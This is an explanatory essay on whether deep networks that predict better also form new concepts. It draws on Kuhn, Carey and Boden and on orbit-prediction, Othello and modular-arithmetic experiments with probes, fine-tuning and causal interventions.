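# Better Prediction and New Concepts in Deep Learning Systems

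## What prediction measures and what a conceptual frame is

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks on examples instead of writing rules by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the outputs match the examples. Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest Go programs all work this way. Most learn by predicting something, such as the next word of a text or the label on a photograph.

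Deep learning systems have become much better at prediction, but a network that predicts better does not necessarily represent its subject in new terms. A network that forecasts the positions of the planets very well may have developed a concept like gravity as its forecasts improved, or it may have nothing inside it that corresponds to gravity. Researchers usually can't distinguish these cases from test scores alone, so they have had to look for other kinds of evidence.

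### Loss, and what a test score measures

A network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The values that the units produce for a given input are the network's activations. Training also requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A common choice for numerical predictions is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the correct values.

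Near the Earth's surface, ignoring air, a dropped object falls 4.9 metres in 1 second, 19.6 metres in 2 and 44.1 metres in 3. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts a distance of w times the square of the time. When w is 4, it predicts 4, 16 and 36 metres, and its loss is 26.46. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss. Here, increasing w lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases w. One step of a reasonable size takes w to about 4.59 and the loss to 3.18. After a few more steps, w settles at 4.9.

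A large language model goes through the same procedure with billions of weights. It assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of a text, and its loss is high when it gave the true fragment a low probability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes this pretraining loss, often restated as "perplexity", as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. He calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so it is only a partial measure even of ability.

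A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because networks can fit random noise perfectly, as Timo Freiesleben points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). Engineers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure accuracy on those. This tests generalisation, meaning whether what a network learned carries over to examples it has not seen. In an ordinary held-out test, the unseen examples come from the same source as the training data. "Improved prediction" here means lower error on such examples. A good held-out score is much weaker evidence of how well a network will handle out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

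People often say "the model got better" without distinguishing between several kinds of progress. In the falling-object model, finer measurements would move w from 4.9 to about 4.905, which is a gain in accuracy. If the model learned from drops of up to 3 seconds and also predicted a 10-second drop correctly, it would generalise further. A better-chosen step size would bring w to 4.9 in one step instead of several, which is a gain in optimisation, because training takes less computation but produces the same model. The terms of the description stay the same in all three cases. They are a time, its square and one number, and the square was in the formula before training began.

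### Frames, and how they change

A conceptual frame is the set of variables, categories and relations a system uses to represent a domain. It determines which hypotheses the system can easily express. A new framing changes those variables, categories or relations rather than finding better values for the existing ones. For example, moving w from 4 to 4.9 improves a value, while treating 4.9 as half of a quantity g that varies from place to place is a new framing. That quantity would also be an abstraction, which is an internal variable that groups different inputs by a shared property and that the system reuses across tasks. Every drop at one spot on the Moon, long or short, has the same g.

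The word "easily" matters in that definition because, by a theorem that Freiesleben cites, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But a given network can learn far fewer functions from a little data, starting from the representation it already has.

The idea of a frame comes from the study of science and of children, and applying it to networks takes some care. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* argues that the methods for studying conceptual change in science and feature change in deep networks can contribute a lot to each other. That seems right, though mostly because researchers who study networks can learn from the obvious mistakes already made in the older literature.

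The best-known account is by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists mostly do "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared paradigm that they take for granted. In a revolution, they rebuild the field "from new fundamentals", often with much the same data. A paradigm is broader than a frame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn used the word both for a community's whole stock of shared theories, instruments and values and for the model solutions that its members imitate. Kuhn also held that theories on either side of a revolution lack a common measure. That claim drew heavy criticism, but a network can acquire a new frame whether or not the claim is true.

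Kuhn's examples show how hard it is to infer the cause of a prediction error from the error itself. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, the predicted motion of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth, was half the observed figure. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that only the mathematics used to apply it had been wrong. Astronomers also knew of a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, which was resolved only with Einstein's general theory of relativity. No one could tell from the size of the errors that the first required better work within the existing frame and the second required a different frame.

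In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (1988) describes what changes more exactly, arguing that having a different concept is not the same as having a different belief. Her main historical example is heat. Today heat is an amount, so the heat in two cups of water is the sum of the heat in each. Temperature is an intensity, and mixing a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit with a cup at 100 degrees gives water at 90, not 180. The seventeenth-century Experimenters of the Academy of Florence, the first group to study heat systematically, used a single concept, "degree of heat", that sometimes behaved like heat in the modern sense and sometimes like temperature.

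In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature, which let him explain what happens when water is mixed with hotter mercury. Equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 reach 120 degrees when mixed, whereas two equal volumes of water at those temperatures would reach 125. The mercury loses 30 degrees, but the water gains only 20. If heat and temperature were the same quantity, 10 degrees would be unaccounted for. Black's distinction explains the result because the water gains as much heat as the mercury loses, but the same amount of heat changes the temperature of mercury more.

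Carey and a colleague, Wiser, examined how the Florentine Experimenters used the term and found that they never measured heat and temperature separately or looked for a relation between them. Carey and Wiser therefore rejected an alternative that Carey takes seriously, that the Experimenters had both concepts but wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together, so that either could stand in for the other. On that reading, Black would only have corrected a belief. The same question arises with a network that responds to two quantities as if they were one. Its behaviour on ordinary data fits both a fused concept and a false belief in a perfect correlation, and we can distinguish them only by examining the variable's role inside the system.

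Separating one concept into two is only one way for a frame to change. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) also lists merging, as when Galileo dropped Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion, and reanalysis, as when Newton turned weight from a property of an object into a relation between objects. Some changes are much milder. A child who learns to tell collies from poodles gains new categories but keeps the old concept of a dog, whereas no theory after Black had any use for "degree of heat".

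*Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) examines why such changes are hard. Most theories of learning describe a learner who tests hypotheses against data and keeps the ones that fit. In the hard cases, the learner at first lacks the means to state the right hypothesis, and so cannot find it by gathering more data of the old kind. Carey's opponents include the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who at one time held that all concepts at the level of single words are innate, which would mean that learning cannot create new ones. Networks complicate this dispute because they can in principle express nearly everything, even though they start with almost nothing in practice.

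Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) draws a similar distinction among new ideas. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules, while transformational creativity changes one of them and makes previously impossible ideas possible. For example, benzene could not be a ring under the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. The chemist Kekulé let the string close on itself, which opened up a new area of chemistry. Boden admits that the distinction is not clear-cut, because even a trivial change of rule permits something new, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Others have objected that transformation is just exploration of the possible rules, but Boden answers that exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged. The objection has some force for neural networks, because gradient descent follows one fixed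 procedure throughout training. But the representation it produces can still change a great deal, and the representation is what matters for a frame.

### Different insides, same score

Two systems reproduce the data from the earlier three drops perfectly. One stores the data in a table. The other computes d = gt²/2, where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, which is 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. Suppose both systems are then used on the Moon, and each receives a single observation, a fall of 0.81 metres in 1 second. The second system only has to change g to 1.62, and its formula then gives the correct distance for 2 seconds, 3.24 metres. The first can update its table entry for 1 second, but its entry for 2 seconds is still 19.6 metres.

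A proper held-out test on Earth would reveal the flaw in a table with only three entries. For 1.5 seconds, one can at best draw a straight line between the neighbouring entries, which gives 12.25 metres where the law gives 11.03. But if the table has an entry for every tenth of a second, this method is never wrong by more than about 1.2 centimetres between 0 and 3 seconds. Such a table would do very well on unseen examples of falls on Earth, and it would still be useless on the Moon.

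However, the law's success there proves less than it seems to, because a table would also succeed if we could multiply all its entries by the same factor. The Moon observation sets that factor at 0.81/4.9, or about 0.165, and 19.6 times that is 3.24. So the experiment rules out a table with fixed entries but not one that can be rescaled. Drops at a single spot on Earth where g is 9.8 also couldn't distinguish the law from the formula d = 4.9t² with 4.9 fixed, because the two always give the same predictions there. And g in this law is still only a number that someone fits for each place. Newton's work was needed to connect it to the mass of the planet or moon and to the orbits that Kepler had described.

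Many internal organisations fit the same data, so accuracy on those data cannot distinguish between them. This is called underdetermination. Freiesleben describes it mathematically. For squared error, the best predictor is the average outcome for each input, written E[Y | X]. But a function can output anything in regions where the data have zero probability and still be optimal. Networks also often have more weights than training examples, which leaves infinitely many settings of the weights that fit the training data exactly. The setting that training reaches depends on the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others when the data allow several. The architecture and the starting weights both affect that bias.

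### Evidence that accuracy leaves out

If researchers can't answer the question from scores alone, they can examine the network's internals, measure how quickly it adapts to a new task, or change the conditions and observe how it behaves.

Researchers usually look inside a network with a linear probe, a linear readout trained to recover a quantity from the network's frozen activations. If a probe can recover g from a network that predicts falls, the activations contain information about g, but that information may come directly from the input. Suppose each input includes a tag for "Earth" or "Moon". The probe can then recover g from the tag alone, whether or not any later step in the network uses it. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or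 alter the concept's role in the prediction. A probe provides evidence only about the first condition.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work out what it takes to satisfy something like the second. They ask when a simple description of a network that ignores most of its detail still gives the right answer after someone changes the network's internal values. Their example takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The simple description has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first two inputs match and one for whether the last two match. The output is whether those two variables agree. In the network, a pair of units represents the first comparison. Both units are at zero when the first two inputs match, and one of them is above zero when they differ.

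When the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match, so the network outputs "agree". The experimenter then overwrites the first pair of units with the values they had on another run, in which the first two inputs differed. The simple description implies that the output should flip to "disagree" even though the inputs have not changed, and it does. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the experimenter changed the supposed concept and the behaviour changed as the description implied.

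Evidence from inside the network is not conclusive either. Geiger and colleagues show that one system can support different sets of variables, depending on which interventions count as basic. Another circuit, with different intermediate variables, translates exactly into theirs. Without some limit on the translations, it is easy to find too many concepts in a network. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Tests of outward behaviour are therefore useful even to people who can examine the network's internals.

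One outward test for a reusable variable is adaptation. Researchers often fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on a new and usually smaller dataset. A system that contains a reusable variable should need few examples, just as the law needed only one drop on the Moon. Freiesleben counts such transfer between tasks as evidence that networks do learn some human concepts. But the rescalable table also adapts quickly, so fast adaptation shows only that the system could easily adjust what the new task required. Identifying what it adjusted takes further tests.

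The other way is to change the conditions and allow no further training. Freiesleben cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It used a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers on a limited range of inputs without representing what makes them right. A photograph of a husky on grass would be enough to reveal this. Changing the conditions can also reveal an outdated frame, which fitted the training data well but doesn't fit the world the system now acts in, as when the Earth table is used on the Moon.

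A network that fails in this way might still contain a suitable variable but not use it on an unfamiliar input. Similarly, Carey argues that an infant's success at a task supports the claim that the infant has the ability it requires, but failure may have a cause other than lacking that ability. Babies between 7 and 12 months keep making a well-known error when searching for hidden objects, at least partly because their control over their own actions is immature.

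The concepts a network learns need not be ones people would recognise. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and thinks networks most likely learn some human concepts and some others. Image classifiers, for instance, rely on predictive textures that people don't use. Boge, another philosopher in this debate, would not call these concepts, only proxies that function as concepts in certain contexts. Either way, a researcher who probes only for textbook quantities could miss a new frame.

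A frame can also be new to a system but already known to others. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever produced them from ideas that are new in history, and puts in the first group the scientific generalisations that programs in the 1980s reached centuries after people had. An idea that is new in history doesn't necessarily involve a new frame. Boden estimates that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time inside spaces they had already opened.

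## Planetary orbits predicted with and without a law of gravity

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler's rules gave very accurate positions, but they didn't explain why the orbits were ellipses, and they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. An astronomer can use either description to predict where a planet will be next month, but Kepler's variables are the size, shape and direction of a whole orbit, while Newton's are masses, distances and forces at a single moment.

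A network that predicts orbits could work in either of these ways, or in some other way. Orbits make a convenient test because researchers can simulate as many solar systems as they like and already know the law that governs their orbits. Three groups have published versions of this test since 2025, and they disagree about what the networks learned.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The simulation recorded every planet's position once a week in half the systems and once every six months in the other half. It left out the weak pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's description therefore fitted the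 training data perfectly, and a network could use it without losing any accuracy on that data.

Transformers usually process text as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. To turn orbits into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol. The coordinates ran from -50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about 0.014 units wide. The training set contained 20 billion tokens. The network, which has 109 million weights, learned to predict each token from the ones before it.

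The network's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. R² compares a model's squared error with the error from always guessing the average, and a perfect score is 1. The figure slightly overstates how well the network did, because repeating a planet's last position already removes about 99.8 per cent of the squared error from guessing the orbit's average position. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than repetition's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

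### The inductive bias probe

Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network modelled orbits in terms of this state. They tested which new tasks the network learned easily, rather than examining its activations, and call this method an inductive bias probe.

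The reasoning starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible function, no learning method does better than any other, so a method that learns some functions well from little data must do worse on others. If a network represents orbits through Newtonian state, its inductive bias should favour other quantities that depend on that state, so it should learn them easily. Testing for this bias is quite close to testing the network's frame.

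In the simplest example, called a lattice, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and the network reads a list of the walker's moves: left, right or stay. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The experimenter gives each position a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. Then the experimenter tosses the coins again and fine-tunes a fresh copy, until there are 100 copies. If the network keeps track of position, each copy should give "right, right, left" and "right" the same label, even if it never saw either list during fine-tuning, and many of the copies should give "right, right" a different label.

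Two scores measure this. Here m_D(x) is the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset D predicts for input x, and φ(x) is the true state underlying x.

- Respecting state (R-IB) is the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
- Distinguishing state (D-IB) is 1 minus the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. Both are needed because a network that output 0 for every input would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

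Orbital states vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers compared degrees of similarity. They made 100 small datasets in which the output was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. They also trained an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. Where the oracle gave two inputs similar outputs, a network with a Newtonian bias should have too. Instead, the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

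### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force itself. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems with varied stars. To see what law the new predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits. Searches on five samples produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

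The researchers replaced the transformer with a very simple method that had access to the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled examples. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they followed five other laws. The five samples, which they call galaxies, were random draws of 1,000 points each from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Probably those predictions followed no simple law and the search fitted their errors differently each time. The formulas also suggest this. Planets in the simulations have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if m₁ is in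 solar masses, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) comes to 0.540 for every planet, regardless of distance.

The failure also occurred in other set-ups. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and let it see part of each test orbit during fine-tuning, but its bias towards Newtonian state was still poor. They also gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of their answers were poor. Those models are well behind current ones, so this small test is weak evidence about language models today.

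### States that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to the lattice and to Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. The training data for the Othello networks listed the moves from 20 million games but didn't show the board. They compared five kinds of network. After training, each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello and always in the lattice, though the lattice figure means little because "stay" is legal everywhere.

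The bias scores were much lower. On the five-position lattice, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer that started from random weights and learned only from the small fine-tuning datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on millions of games had therefore made the network worse at telling different boards apart.

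Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group states by which moves are allowed next. Two Othello boards can differ in several squares and still allow exactly the same legal moves. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. To test the idea, the researchers calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. All five networks scored lower on the first group in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew one that had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

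This is to be expected if a network's categories follow its training objective. A player who only has to name a legal move can ignore differences between boards that don't affect which moves are legal. The merging was only partial, though, since a score of 0.46 is well above 0.

Vafa and colleagues also write that the networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks", which is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more pieces on the board. The transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for a transformer without that training. On a question about the top and bottom halves of the board, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent. Something about the board clearly carried over to the new tasks. Networks with better bias scores also tended to do better on these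 tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, so the probe seems to measure something useful.

### Building in some of the physics

Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and others, who in 2023 recovered Newton's law of gravity from a graph neural network trained on orbital data. Such a network treats each body as a node and computes an interaction for each pair. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into theirs, so the network started with the frame, in this report's terms, of explaining motion through forces. It only had to learn the formula for how the force depends on the bodies.

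In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether something much weaker would be enough. They made three changes to the transformer's set-up, none of which involves gravity.

The first concerns the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins has an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents it inside the network. The embeddings start out random, so two neighbouring bins are no more alike than two distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. To test how well it had learned this, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the trained network released by Vafa and colleagues. The probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. When they drew a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network with a poor map of space will have trouble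 calculating the distances used in Newton's law.

In a simpler experiment on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall in the map roughly followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Longer embeddings stopped helping beyond about 8 numbers.

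The bins also make gravity harder to detect. By a rough calculation, the sun's gravity bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 astronomical units in one week, almost exactly one bin. At Jupiter's distance the effect is 27 times weaker, a small fraction of a bin, and most of the simulated planets were farther out than that. A network could hardly detect the force on such a planet from a few neighbouring positions in the weekly data, so it had to use a long stretch of the orbit.

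Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found it worked less well. Small errors build up when the network generates an orbit by feeding its own predictions back in as inputs. Its inputs during training were always exact, so it never learned to handle such errors, and they grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit these errors by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

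The second change deals with this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, while the network still has to predict the true next position. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and continuous coordinates then gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when the training set was large, which is probably what Vafa and colleagues encountered.

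### Two past positions or a hundred

With these two changes the network predicted well, but it still didn't form a precise representation of force. As a third change, Liu and colleagues limited the network's input to two past positions, because Newton's law needs only two to predict the next one.

In their simulations, GM (the gravitational constant times the star's mass) is always 1, and positions are 0.2 time units apart. If r stands for a position measured from the star, and |r| for its distance, the next position is approximately

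r(next) = 2r(now) − r(previous) − GM(0.2)² r(now)/|r(now)|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term is the pull of gravity. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, -0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would go on to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, so the planet arrives at (0.980, 0.199), its next position on the circle.

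A network that sees 100 positions can instead work out which ellipse they lie on and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of context and fitted linear probes to their activations. In the network with two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, with only about 0.9. In the network with 100 positions, they recovered the ellipse parameters at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. Between these extremes, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew.

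Both networks received enough information to compute both the planet's elliptical orbit and the force on it. When GM is known, two successive positions determine the planet's velocity and therefore its whole ellipse, and the current position alone determines the force. So the probes detected a difference in what the networks had computed from their inputs.

The network with the long context, which fits ellipses, predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If the previous position is wrong by 0.001, the straight-line part of Newton's step repeats that error every time, and after 50 steps the planet is off by about 0.05, even without counting the effect of gravity. A fit to 100 positions averages out most such errors. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their test error would have picked the Keplerian one, even though its representation is further from Newton's.

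Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data. There is reason to doubt this for the network they trained, because two positions are enough to predict the next one only if every star has the same mass, as in their data. Around a star twice as heavy, a planet that had been at (0.980, -0.199) and then at (1, 0) would go next to (0.940, 0.199), but the star's greater mass can't be inferred from the first two positions. Vafa and colleagues' stars varied tenfold in mass, so a network would have needed at least three positions to infer the star's mass and predict the planet's motion properly.

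The "force" in Liu and colleagues' experiment is also a narrower concept than Newton's. Because GM is fixed and the data include no planetary masses, it depends only on the planet's position. Their network learned to represent the inverse-square pull of one particular star, which is impressive for a general-purpose architecture, but the task didn't require a concept of mass.

### The objection that fine-tuning destroys the physics

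*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) disputes a point on which both earlier groups agree, that the original transformer lacked a Newtonian model. It argues that the network did encode the physics, and that Vafa and colleagues destroyed that encoding by fine-tuning the network. On this view, an inductive bias probe changes the encoding it is supposed to measure.

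Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen. They fitted a linear probe to activations from one of its later layers to predict the force on the planet, then tested it on 50 sets of orbits that differed systematically from the training data. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, its own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the force was much easier to recover from the network's activations than from its input.

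Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and that the activations there no longer resembled the original ones. Among the neurons that changed the most, the best correlation with the planet's speed and distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not change. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the sun and most forces were of similar size. With so little variety, a network can lower its loss without representing how force depends on distance.

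Fine-tuning can also lead researchers to overestimate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict the behaviour of simulated gas. All of them did badly on one simulation, of a supernova. When the networks were frozen, probes recovered almost nothing about the gas's internal energy, with an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuned networks would have concluded that the originals understood supernovae, when they had learned the energy task during fine-tuning.

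This is a serious objection to treating fine-tuned performance as a measure of what a network had learned beforehand. It weakens the specific findings about orbits less than the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 suggests. The narrow data with a single star mass match Vafa and colleagues' test on our own solar system. But narrow data cannot explain the five strange formulas, which they obtained after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of many masses, or the results from their 100 small datasets, which didn't come from our solar system alone.

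The frozen probe and the fine-tuned network also appear to differ in their training data. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for training the probe, whereas the fine-tuned network had to adapt to the small, narrow dataset. Part of the gap may therefore come from the data rather than from unfreezing the weights. One could test this by fitting the frozen probe to the same narrow data and seeing whether it still reached 0.91.

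Their own symbolic regression is not very reassuring either. The best formula from the frozen probe was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term involving a sine. The first part has the right dependence on distance but leaves out the masses. A simpler formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that gets stronger with distance. The frozen network seems to contain Newton's law only roughly. That is still more than one would expect from Liu and colleagues, who write in the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* that the law is "impossible to learn" without the right inductive biases.

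### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper contains part of one. They point out that probes may be able to read many different descriptions of the state from the same activations, and that a successful probe cannot show which one the network uses. They also varied the amount of fine-tuning in Othello. If fine-tuning destroyed a good representation of the board, a very short run should have given better scores than a long one. Between 10 and 500 steps, the transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.78 to 0.71, but its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.59 to 0.63. This doesn't look like progressive destruction, although 10 steps may be too few to learn the new task. Nobody has reported the same check for orbits.

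Their point about probes has since gained support from Internò and Klindt, who both worked on the objection. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from a network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. The random network computes so many functions of its input that some combination of them comes close to almost any smooth quantity.

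The two quantities explained about 20 per cent of the variation in activity in a wide random network and 99 per cent in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues tested image models, not orbit models, and these scored well above random networks but far below the ideal case. For orbits, Internò and colleagues report a control probe on the raw coordinates but not one on an untrained transformer, so we can't tell how much of the 0.91 comes from training.

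A model may not use a quantity in its predictions even if training put that quantity there. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning program an internal model that stored the exact state of the cart and pole, then added noise to the rule that the model used to predict the next state. A probe still recovered the current state perfectly, but the planner performed worse as the noise increased because the model's dynamics were wrong. Newton's law is a claim about dynamics, so a probe that reads the force at one moment doesn't show whether the model correctly predicts the motion that follows.

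Decoding a force from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The fine-tuning test doesn't settle this either, because a network could use force to predict positions and still fail to connect it to a new output after seeing a few examples. The two sides have mostly measured different things. Internò and colleagues tested whether the force can be decoded, and Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network easily builds on it when learning something new. It is quite possible that the force can be roughly decoded but the network doesn't easily build on it.

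*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports a more direct test on other networks, which simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. The researchers found directions in the activations that corresponded to things like the position of the ball. When they shifted the activations along those directions, the networks' predictions changed correspondingly. Changing a network's predictions this way may be harder in networks that learn physics from video. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues had to shift dozens of probe directions together to change the direction of motion that such a network represented. They take this as evidence against compact variables of the kind found in a physics engine.

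None of the three groups reports doing this to a network that predicts orbits. The experiment would be fairly simple with Liu and colleagues' two-position network. A researcher would give the network the positions (0.980, -0.199) and (1, 0), find the activations from which the probe reads the force, and change them so that the probe's reading doubles. If the network uses that force as Newton's rule does, its next prediction should move from (0.980, 0.199) to about (0.940, 0.199).

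## How a network learns modular arithmetic

Researchers have made this kind of change to small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, and have worked out almost completely how some of them calculate. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). With a modulus of 113 instead of 12, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

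The network receives each number as a separate symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 37 comes after 36 or that 100 is larger than 50, so the network has to learn how the symbols are related from examples such as "100, 50, answer 37". With a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can train on some of them and test on all the rest. A table of the training pairs would contain every training answer but would be useless on the test. Unlike the table of falling objects, it couldn't be interpolated, because the symbols have no order.

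### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. It became almost perfectly accurate on that half in under 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to become almost perfect on it. The researchers named this delayed improvement "grokking".

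The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the network had 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing another 1 per cent increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. This technique more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other techniques tested.

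Long training did not always produce a general method. For x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), the networks memorised the training set but never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

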